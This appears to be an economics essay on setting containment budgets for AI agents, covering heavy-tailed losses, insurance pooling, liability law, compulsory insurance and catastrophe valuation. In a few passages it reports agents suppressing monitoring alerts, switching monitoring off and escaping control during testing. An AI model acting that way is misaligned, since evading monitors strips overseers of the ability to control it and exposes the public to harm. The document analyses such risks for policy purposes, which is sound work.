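Firms usually share large, rare losses through insurance. An insurer collects premiums from many firms and relies on the average of many independent losses being easier to predict than any one of them. This works when the tail index is above 1, but when the index is below 1, the average can be harder to predict than a single loss.

Suppose two firms face independent Pareto losses with tail index a, and agree that each will pay half of the total. A firm then pays more than a large amount x if the two losses add up to more than 2x. When this happens, it is nearly always because one loss exceeds 2x by itself. The chance that a given loss exceeds 2x is 1/2^a times the chance that it exceeds x, but either of the two losses could be that large. Pooling therefore multiplies a firm's chance of paying more than x by about 2/2^a, or 2^(1−a). With n firms, the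 factor is n^(1−a).

| Tail index | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 2.0 |

A pool of ten firms more than halves each member's chance of a very large bill when the tail exponent a is 4/3, but doubles it when a is 0.7. Each member pays only a tenth of its own losses, but also a tenth of everyone else's. At a = 0.7, disasters large enough for a tenth to be ruinous are so common that sharing them increases each member's risk.

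That calculation is an approximation for large x. Chen and Wang report a stronger theorem from *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022). When a is 1 or less, a pooled share is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given amount. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then refuse to pool, whatever their attitude to risk. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, prove that spreading the losses more evenly raises that probability further. Their result also covers losses that occur only after a triggering event, as in the running example, where nine years in ten have no failure. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, reviews extensions to losses that do not all follow the same distribution.

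The theorem could also apply inside a single firm that divides its work among ten unrelated AI systems, expecting a failure in any of them to cost a tenth as much. If a is 0.7, the split doubles the chance of a very large total loss. If all ten systems always failed together, the split would make no difference. Chen and Wang cite research showing that, when averages are infinite, more closely linked losses can make a very large total less likely, the opposite of the usual rule. These results don't justify relying on one system, because nobody has shown that losses from agents have an index this low or shrink in proportion to the work assigned.

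Real insurers limit their payouts, which makes the average loss they cover finite again. Whether pooling then helps depends on the model. In one that Chen and Wang describe, insurers again prefer to share risks. In another, a small pool is worse than none and only a large one helps, so insurers may stay out because no one wants to start small. Pal and colleagues show that a market for cyber reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, can similarly fail even when its members together have enough money to cover the losses. They call for governments to step in.

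### What happened when banks tried

Banks have already tried to base large financial decisions on data like these. The international Basel II rules required them to hold capital against operational losses, which include fraud, lawsuits and system failures. A bank using the most advanced approach built its own model and held enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in a thousand. A containment budget is spent on preventing losses rather than covering them, but it also depends on the size of rare losses.

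Early data on operational losses already showed heavy tails. Chen and Wang describe a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli of losses collected by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the rules for banks. Across eight lines of business, the tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, two of them significantly. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, drew attention to how infinite averages would affect the banks' models and the supposed benefits of diversification. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007) thought it over-optimistic to expect tools for measuring market risk to transfer easily to operational risk.

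A one-in-a-thousand loss is always finite, even when the average loss is infinite, but banks still found it extremely hard to estimate. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, point out that many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data. They fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of an unnamed American bank's losses and found that many versions of the curve matched the data almost equally well. Depending on the version, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital. The estimates varied this much even though the lognormal has a finite average.

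Banks tried to make up for the shortage of loss data by sharing it. One consortium, ORX, had 65 members and about 350,000 recorded losses. But the largest losses had the most influence on the results, so one bank's disaster could raise the capital that other banks had to hold. ORX removed identifying details, which made it hard for a bank to prove that a particular loss was irrelevant to its own business. Banks that had never helped set the LIBOR interest rate could end up holding extra capital because other banks were fined for rigging it.

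The models also gave banks little reason to improve. A new record loss raised a bank's required capital even if the bank had since fixed the weakness that caused it. American regulators feared that banks would manipulate subjective judgments about their controls, and in practice they let those judgments raise required capital but not lower it. A containment budget based only on past losses would have a similar defect, because it would not reflect a better sandbox until years had passed without failures.

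In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed replacing banks' internal models with a single formula based on financial statements and a bank's own past losses. The committee's review had found that differences between the models made banks' capital figures hard to compare. Its announcement called the modelling "unduly complex" and said it had left some banks with too little capital. The committee published the final version in December 2017, and ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* notes that it lets each country decide how to use the loss data.

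Ames and colleagues had proposed milder remedies. Regulators could use data from many banks to set the shape of the tail for everyone, and leave each bank to estimate only the scale of its losses. Alternatively, banks could estimate a less extreme loss, such as the one they would exceed in one year in twenty, and multiply it by a factor that regulators chose.

Firms that run AI agents could copy the first remedy by agreeing on a shared tail index. At an index of 1.2, the average loss is six times the minimum, so the firm in the running example would use an average loss of $30 million and spend $0.72 million. A few new incidents would no longer change the budget sharply. However, an index of 1.05 would give a budget two and a half times as large, and the available loss data could not show which index was right.

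## Whose losses enter the calculation

Maillart and Sornette estimated a tail index of 0.7 for stolen identities. A Pareto distribution with that index has an infinite average, so the spending formula gives no answer. An individual firm can still calculate a budget, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If a containment failure does $50 billion of damage and the firm has $1 billion, the firm goes bankrupt and other people bear the remaining $49 billion, which economists call an external loss. A firm that leaves out external losses will get a finite budget, but it will probably be too small.

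### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay all the damages they owe "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

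In Shavell's model, care costs x, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm l. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)l. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y, where y is less than l, minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so spends too little on care. This is the Gordon–Loeb problem with the loss reduced from l to y.

Shavell assumes that every accident does the same amount of harm. When losses vary, the firm counts each one in full up to its assets, C, and counts anything larger as C. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index a, other than 1, the average loss it counts is

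m + m((C/m)^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

The table applies this to the running example, with a = 0.7 and a minimum loss of $5 million. All the figures are illustrative.

| Largest loss counted | Share of failures that cost more | Average loss counted ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12% | 29 | 0.7 |
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 70 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 151 | 2.3 |
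| $100 billion | 0.1% | 314 | 3.5 |

If the firm owns $1 billion and the total harm from a failure cannot exceed $100 billion, the firm will spend $1.4 million, although $3.5 million would be best for everyone together. Only about 1 failure in 40 costs more than the firm owns, but those failures are so large that 78% of the average harm falls on other people.

The additional $2.1 million would reduce the expected harm by $4.4 million a year, but by its own accounts the firm would be $1.1 million a year worse off. Better estimates would not change the firm's decision, because it has already estimated its own losses correctly.

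The firm will also run some agents that it should not run at all. Containment and expected losses cost the firm $3.2 million a year, so it will run the agents if they earn more than that. With the containment it chooses, the full cost to society is $9.8 million.

Shavell proved that injurers with few enough assets take no care. In the example, a firm that owns $5 million or less spends nothing. A richer company could lower its best budget by putting its agents in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary owned $100 million, its best budget would be $0.7 million, half of what the parent would have spent. Courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if the parent has money at stake and can control what the subsidiary does.

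### External losses in the Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) extended the original model to external losses. They split the loss into a private part, L_P, and an external part, L_E. The firm still minimises S × L_P + z, where z is its security spending and S is the resulting probability of a breach. The best budget for society minimises S × (L_P + L_E) + z, so the last dollar spent should prevent a dollar of expected loss, counting the firm's losses and everyone else's.

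The 37% ceiling then applies to the sum of the private and external expected losses, under the same conditions on S as before. If there are external losses and a firm ignores them, it spends too little, unless the best budget is zero even when they are counted.

For the firm with $1 billion, the expected private loss before any spending is $7 million a year and the ceiling is $2.6 million. Counting external losses raises the ceiling to $11.5 million. The best budget rises much less, from $1.4 million to $3.5 million, because in this family of curves it grows roughly with the square root of the loss. A manager who spent $2.6 million, the ceiling based on private losses alone, would still be $0.9 million short of the best budget for society.

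Even a firm that stays solvent may not pay for all the losses it causes, because victims may never find out whose agent harmed them or may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If the firm bore only half of every loss, its best budget would fall from $1.4 million to about $1 million. Better liability rules can close that gap by making it easier for victims to recover what they lost, but victims still cannot collect money that the firm does not have.

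### Strict liability

Under American negligence law, a victim must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will be difficult to show when AI causes the harm. The article summary *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* explains that the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system doesn't count as one.

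Weil would apply strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Strict liability would help victims of routine and large losses. It would not lead the firm in the example to spend more than $1.4 million, since that figure already assumes the firm pays for as much of the losses as it can. Weil accepts this limit and expects most of the harm from AI to come in cases where no court could collect the damages.

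A negligence rule can do better in principle, because a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. Suppose the courts required firms to spend $3.5 million. A firm with $1 billion would still ignore the requirement, since complying costs more than the $3.2 million it would otherwise expect to pay. But a firm with more than about $1.4 billion would comply, even though the harm could reach $100 billion.

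A negligence rule only works if the courts know how much containment is enough. Economists also disagree about whether negligence or strict liability produces more care from firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell favors negligence, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability does better when care costs money, as containment does.

### Punitive damages for near misses

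In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, to charge firms for catastrophes in advance. When a firm caused a harm it could pay for, and that harm was correlated with a catastrophe it could not pay for, the court would add damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

In the running example, courts would have to add about $250 million to the damages for each failure before the firm would raise its budget to $3.5 million. The median failure does $13.5 million of harm, and the firm would pay nearly 20 times that amount for it.

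American law does not currently allow this. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the proposal may be unconstitutional and that harms correlated with catastrophe may be hard to identify. Courts would have to estimate the correlation case by case, and Trout suspects that firms would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

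Weil concedes a more basic weakness, which is that companies that expect few near misses will expect few punitive damages, however likely they think a catastrophe is. Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

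Without that condition, punitive damages after incidents like Anthropic's would mostly encourage a laboratory to check its network settings rather than make its models less reckless. To apply the condition, a court would have to decide how much a better-isolated test environment reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

### Compulsory insurance

A firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it, because part of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would otherwise leave to the victims. That part is 70% of the premium for full cover in Shavell's small example, and 78% for the firm with $1 billion. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no cover.

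Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. If the insurer can observe how much the firm spends on containment and sets a fair premium accordingly, the firm minimises its spending plus the premium by spending $3.5 million. If the insurer cannot observe the spending, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, so the firm spends nothing. The chance of failure then stays at 10%, and the fair premium is $31 million a year. Victims are compensated, but failure is more likely than if the firm had gone uninsured and spent $1.4 million.

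Shavell expected insurers to do well with equipment they can inspect and badly with behaviour. Containment involves both. An insurer can confirm that a sandbox exists, but staff can misconfigure it the next day. Logs from a monitor would help if the insurer could trust them. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's own discovery, announced in October, that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

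Weil supports compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, because it brings in a more cautious decision-maker, the insurer. A developer that could not buy an affordable policy could not train or release the model. But Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can also shut out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. In practice, no insurer is likely to offer one firm $100 billion of cover.

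### The nuclear model

The nuclear industry faced the same obstacle. The United States dealt with it in the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability for an accident and required reactor operators to carry insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for developers of frontier models. It would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers' liability would be strict, exclusive (nobody else would have to pay) and capped, and they would have to carry insurance.

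Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays to the value of its assets, so a legal cap set well above those assets, with insurance up to the cap, increases the loss the developer has to consider. In the running example, a $10 billion cap would raise the firm's budget from $1.4 million to $2.3 million if the insurer could observe containment. That would remove about three-quarters of the avoidable cost to society, even though the insurance would cover only a tenth of the largest possible loss.

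Trout argues that raising a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their activity rather than take more care. Whether this is right depends on the tail of the loss distribution. With a tail index of 0.7, raising the cap on both harm and liability from $200 billion to $2 trillion would increase the firm's best budget from $3.9 million to $5.8 million, but with an index of 4/3, the budget would barely change.

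The case for the nuclear model also rests on insurers' work to improve safety. Nuclear insurers pool their money in a single body that covers liability to outsiders, so no competitor can undercut its standards. It sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares recommendations with the operators. The industry also has its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly, because they would have too few past losses to price the risk without studying how it arises.

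An AI insurer might find inspection harder, because a reactor's design changes slowly while a laboratory may replace its models several times a year. Trout would make developers exclusively liable because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, but the firms that deploy agents decide what those agents can reach. A deployer that owed nothing to outsiders would have less reason to narrow the excessive privileges that Choi describes.

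Pricing has been a weakness even in the nuclear system. The government charged operators a fee for promising to cover losses beyond their insurance, and based it on each plant's maximum power output. As Trout notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, an operator could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant. A similar fee on AI agents would add to the cost of running them without changing the best containment budget.

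For losses too large for any insurer, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on its risk. Experts and developers would estimate the risk in regular surveys, and the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, which rewards honesty under certain conditions. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. The scheme needs much more testing, as Trout acknowledges. But unlike any form of liability, it makes developers pay before a disaster, so the fee could influence them even if nobody were left to compensate afterwards.

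### Insurance for AI agents in 2026

The insurance that firms can buy, however, increasingly excludes AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to outsiders, and professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers preparing for such exclusions in August.

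Many other policies do not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad AI exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty", as reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

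An insurance exclusion can improve containment if the firm knows about it. The firm in the example would spend nothing if it had full cover at a fixed premium, and $1.4 million if it knew it had no cover. If it thought it had an even chance of being paid, it would budget for half its loss and spend $0.8 million. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies that have lost cover don't know it.

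Specialist cover does exist, and *Acting with AI* (2026) mentions AI liability products from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. The limit matters when a firm compares such policies. In the running example, a hypothetical policy with a $25 million limit would pay in full for about two-thirds of failures but would cover only 5% of the average harm.

There is little evidence yet that better containment lowers premiums. Kenneally says standard cyber-security controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company would benefit if insurers believed this, and many of those incidents may have had nothing to do with agents. If the figure is even roughly right, a discount for standard controls would reward the wrong spending.

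Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This would come close to meeting Shavell's condition that the insurer can observe care. Harbor would also have a reason to make its controls work, because it would lose money if they failed. However, it has just raised $10 million, and one average failure would cost $20 million at the running example's original figure. Without a larger insurer behind it, Harbor could cover only small losses.

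### What California's lawsuit adds

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

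If the court agrees, negligence in similar cases may be easier to prove than Weil feared. A victim of this attack could name a reasonable precaution, since OpenAI already had monitors that it had not run on the test.

Another objection in the complaint is that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves against AI companies' experiments. This spending is also an external loss, and it occurs even in years when no agent escapes. The running example leaves it out, so it understates how much society would want the firm to spend.

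It is hard to say how much the lawsuit adds to a laboratory's expected private loss. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

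Penalties can make up for missing liability only if they are frequent or very large. In the running example, external losses average $244 million per failure. If the state sued after one failure in ten, the average penalty would have to be about $2.4 billion for the firm to take those losses into account, but the firm has only $1 billion. OpenAI could pay far more than that, but its agents could also do more harm.

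Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue and change those practices. An order to improve containment avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a firm can obey it without being rich enough to pay for a catastrophe. Shavell sees the same advantage in safety regulation, but notes that the authority has to know what to require and that a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

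California says it lacks much of the information it needs to decide on suitable fixes. In the complaint, it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

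## Putting a price on catastrophe

Even if the law made a firm pay for all the harm its agents did, the firm would still need to put a money value on that harm, which might include deaths in the worst containment failures. Gordon and Loeb left catastrophic losses out of their model. Other economists have tried to include them in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the money value of its benefits.

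### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate it from surveys, from purchases such as bicycle helmets, and from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

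The $10 million figure is a price for small changes in the risk of death, and few people would accept certain death for that amount. It can still apply to a catastrophe that would kill millions, because each person's chance of dying in one may be small. But the method only adds up deaths, so it values 330 million deaths in one event the same as 330 million separate deaths and puts no value on the loss of a civilisation or of future generations.

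Suppose that in the running example, whose figures are illustrative, 1 containment failure in 1,000 kills 10,000 people. That is an average of 10 deaths per failure. Valued at $10 million each, these deaths raise the average loss from $20 million to $120 million and the best budget from $0.5 million to $1.95 million.

### Jones's model of national spending

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to human extinction caused by AI. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of its people. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk of death over the next decade.

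Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid, so the comparison is only suggestive. The value of a statistical life gives a firmer starting point. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spreading that sum over ten to twenty years would justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year, if the money removed the whole risk.

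Jones's model allows for money that removes only part of it. People divide their income, y, between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the benefit they get from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts the future. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range.

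| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk either happens or passes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across the simulations, the best share averages 8.1%, and it is at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. These figures exclude future generations. If people care about a future population as large as today's, the average rises to 18.4%.

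The runs that gave zero combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Under Jones's risk curve, even the first dollar reduces the risk by only a limited amount, so it can save less than a dollar, as in the running example when protection was unproductive. The ranges for the risk, the removable share and the effectiveness of spending all start at zero, which guarantees many such cases. When Jones widened the risk range to 0–10%, only 13% of runs gave zero.

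The main results seem too high, however, because Jones counts all ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when weighing the spending against the benefit. At the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP. This lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP at the value of life Jones uses.

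If the model counted the cost of all ten years, the first dollar would prevent about 42 cents of expected loss, and the best baseline budget would be zero. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that some spending would be worthwhile in about 15% of runs rather than 67%.

The case for large spending then depends on a higher risk or more effective measures. With the costs corrected, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year if the extinction risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though some of that danger may lie beyond the next decade. The baseline also uses a very pessimistic assumption about effectiveness, that spending about $28 trillion, a full year's American GDP, would eliminate only half of the removable risk.

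### From a national share to one laboratory

One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. That sum covers every way of reducing the risk, including alignment research and public health measures against AI-designed diseases, so dividing it among the laboratories would not give sensible containment budgets. To set its containment budget, a laboratory needs to know how likely its own agents are to cause a catastrophe and how much its containment would reduce that chance.

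The next table adds such a danger to the running example. It assumes that a small share of containment failures would kill all 330 million Americans, that each life is valued at $10 million, and that spending reduces these failures by the same proportion as other containment failures.

| Share of failures that kill everyone in the country | Average loss per failure, including deaths ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) |
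|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 23 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 350 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,020 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,300,020 | 406 |

No laboratory has evidence that could show which of these rows applies. Valuing everyone else in the world at the same amount per person would multiply the larger budgets by about five. The table also relies on a spending curve that nobody has measured at such levels. A $40 million budget is best only if it would make failures about 80 times rarer.

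The value of containment at one laboratory also depends on what other organisations do. Containment saves fewer lives if a rival's agents would probably cause the same catastrophe anyway, and defences elsewhere can reduce its value too. Shulman and Thornley give the example of two measures against engineered diseases, each of which would halve a 1% risk if used alone. The second measure adopted removes only a quarter of a percentage point, because the first has already halved the risk.

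Even with a correct figure, a laboratory would not choose to spend the money, because most of the loss would fall on others. Jones leaves this problem open and asks whether governments should tax the processors that run AI and use the revenue for safety research.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones's model gives a finite answer because it puts a finite value on the rest of people's lives. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that without a limit of this kind, cost-benefit analysis may give no answer at all. Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, called the result the "dismal theorem". Its subject is how much a society would give up now for one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future. The argument has three premises:

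1. A catastrophe could push future consumption arbitrarily close to zero.
2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so people have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations.
3. As consumption approaches zero, an extra unit of it becomes valuable without limit. In Weitzman's usual case, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

The second premise produces the heavy tail. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution. If people knew its spread, they could treat extreme outcomes as extremely rare. Because they don't know it, they have to average over all the spreads that fit the data, including very wide ones. The average is a Student-t distribution. It looks much like the normal in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. More data increase that power, but the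 tails never become as thin as those of a normal distribution.

The tail probabilities then shrink too slowly to offset the third premise. Suppose they shrink with the tenth power of the fall in the logarithm of consumption. Doubling that fall from 10 units to 20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely, but makes an extra unit of consumption about 485 million times more valuable. Worse outcomes therefore add more and more to the expected value of that extra unit, which is infinite. Weitzman concludes that society would give up everything it has to avoid the tail.

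If a firm's expected loss were infinite, it could not compare two containment plans that each left some chance of the worst outcome, because both would have an infinite expected cost. Weitzman sees a similar difficulty in climate policy, because remedies such as nuclear power and engineering the atmosphere may carry their own small chances of extreme harm.

Weitzman did not think society should really spend everything. To get a finite result, the paper sets a lowest possible level of consumption, which depends on how much a society values its own survival. Call that value λ, measured in years of consumption per person. In Weitzman's usual case, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a probability q of the final catastrophe is

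qλ/(1 + qλ)

The value of an ordinary statistical life is about 100 years' consumption. If civilisation is worth the same amount per person (λ = 100) and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, society should give up 33% of its consumption. That share rises to 83% if civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, and to 98% if it is worth a hundred times as much. Weitzman could offer no good way to choose between these values.

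### Objections to the theorem

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, disputes each of these premises. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) sets out his objections in more detail.

Nordhaus shows that the third premise has absurd consequences. He imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. In practice, people accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely so.

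Nordhaus disputes the second premise, arguing that scientists have evidence beyond a sample of past outcomes. Physics may set an upper limit on the uncertain quantity, and he cites a proof by Costello and others that such a limit removes the infinity. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, but laboratories have no comparable record for AI agents.

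Nordhaus also looked at how far economies have actually fallen, using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Among all declines of at least 15%, the tail index was about 4.2. The total stays finite if the index is above the strength of people's aversion to risk, which Weitzman usually sets at 2. (Nordhaus's own threshold is less strict by one, apparently because it confuses the probability of exceeding a given size with the density.)

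That evidence is weaker for the largest collapses. Among declines of more than 70%, the index was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the true value could easily be below 2. Also, none of these disasters struck every country at once, as an AI catastrophe might.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy. This objection matters more for a budget, because the decision depends on how much of the danger a policy removes. If no available measure could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect spending, however bad they are. A laboratory should therefore ask which catastrophes its sandbox could stop. It may not be able to stop one that begins with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) running on someone else's computers.

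*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) answers the earlier of Nordhaus's two papers. Weitzman agrees that the infinity is easy to remove by cutting off the tail or changing the value placed on near-zero consumption. But the result is then a very large number that depends on where the analyst made the cut, and nobody has good grounds for choosing that point.

Weitzman also argues in the reply that a policymaker who thinks a heavy tail and a thin tail equally likely should lean towards the heavy one when setting policy, because wrongly ignoring a heavy tail does much more harm than wrongly assuming one. He compares this to a homeowner whose two equally credible advisers disagree about whether to buy fire insurance. The comparison supports a larger budget but does not show how much larger it should be.

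Nordhaus's objections rule out the infinite answer, because any plausible limit on the loss makes the answer finite. Weitzman's point about the cut-off still holds, though, and it applies to the running example, where the best budget ranged from $0.6 million to $406 million depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

Both economists thought the argument might apply to catastrophes other than climate change. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possibilities, though in 2009 he considered climate change more worrying. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one of the more exotic candidates.

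### Several catastrophes at once

A government that priced each catastrophe separately could still spend the wrong amount in total. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why with an example of two disasters, each of which would halve consumption and is certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents it. People have the same attitude to risk as in Weitzman's usual case, and preventing either disaster costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the future date.

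If there were only one disaster, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption. When a second is also on the way, preventing either one alone is worth 40%, because people who will be poorer value what they have left more highly. Each project costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But preventing both is worth only 60%, less than the 80% you get by adding the two values. After paying for the first project, people would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the second disaster, which is less than the 35% it costs, so society should prevent exactly one.

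Dealing with the worst disaster first and then considering the others can also fail. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters, where the first is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one. But the best policy overall is to prevent the second and third and accept the first.

These effects arise when projects are large compared with the whole economy. One laboratory's containment budget is far too small to change national consumption, so its costs and benefits can be assessed separately from those of other projects. A programme costing 8% of GDP has to be weighed together with protection against pandemics and nuclear war, because the same taxpayers would have to pay for all of them.

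The risk of one deadly catastrophe also reduces the benefit of preventing another. If people may die in a pandemic before an AI catastrophe happens, preventing the AI catastrophe saves fewer years of life. Jones notes that an analyst could include such risks by discounting the future more heavily, and expects the effect to be small if the other risks are small.

### Whether invented probabilities are good enough

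Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they use only standard cost-benefit rules and ignore future generations. Their proposal is a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they calculate the package's benefit as follows:

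1. The package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. In such a catastrophe, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, since the world has fewer than 9 billion people. With 330 million Americans, the package saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
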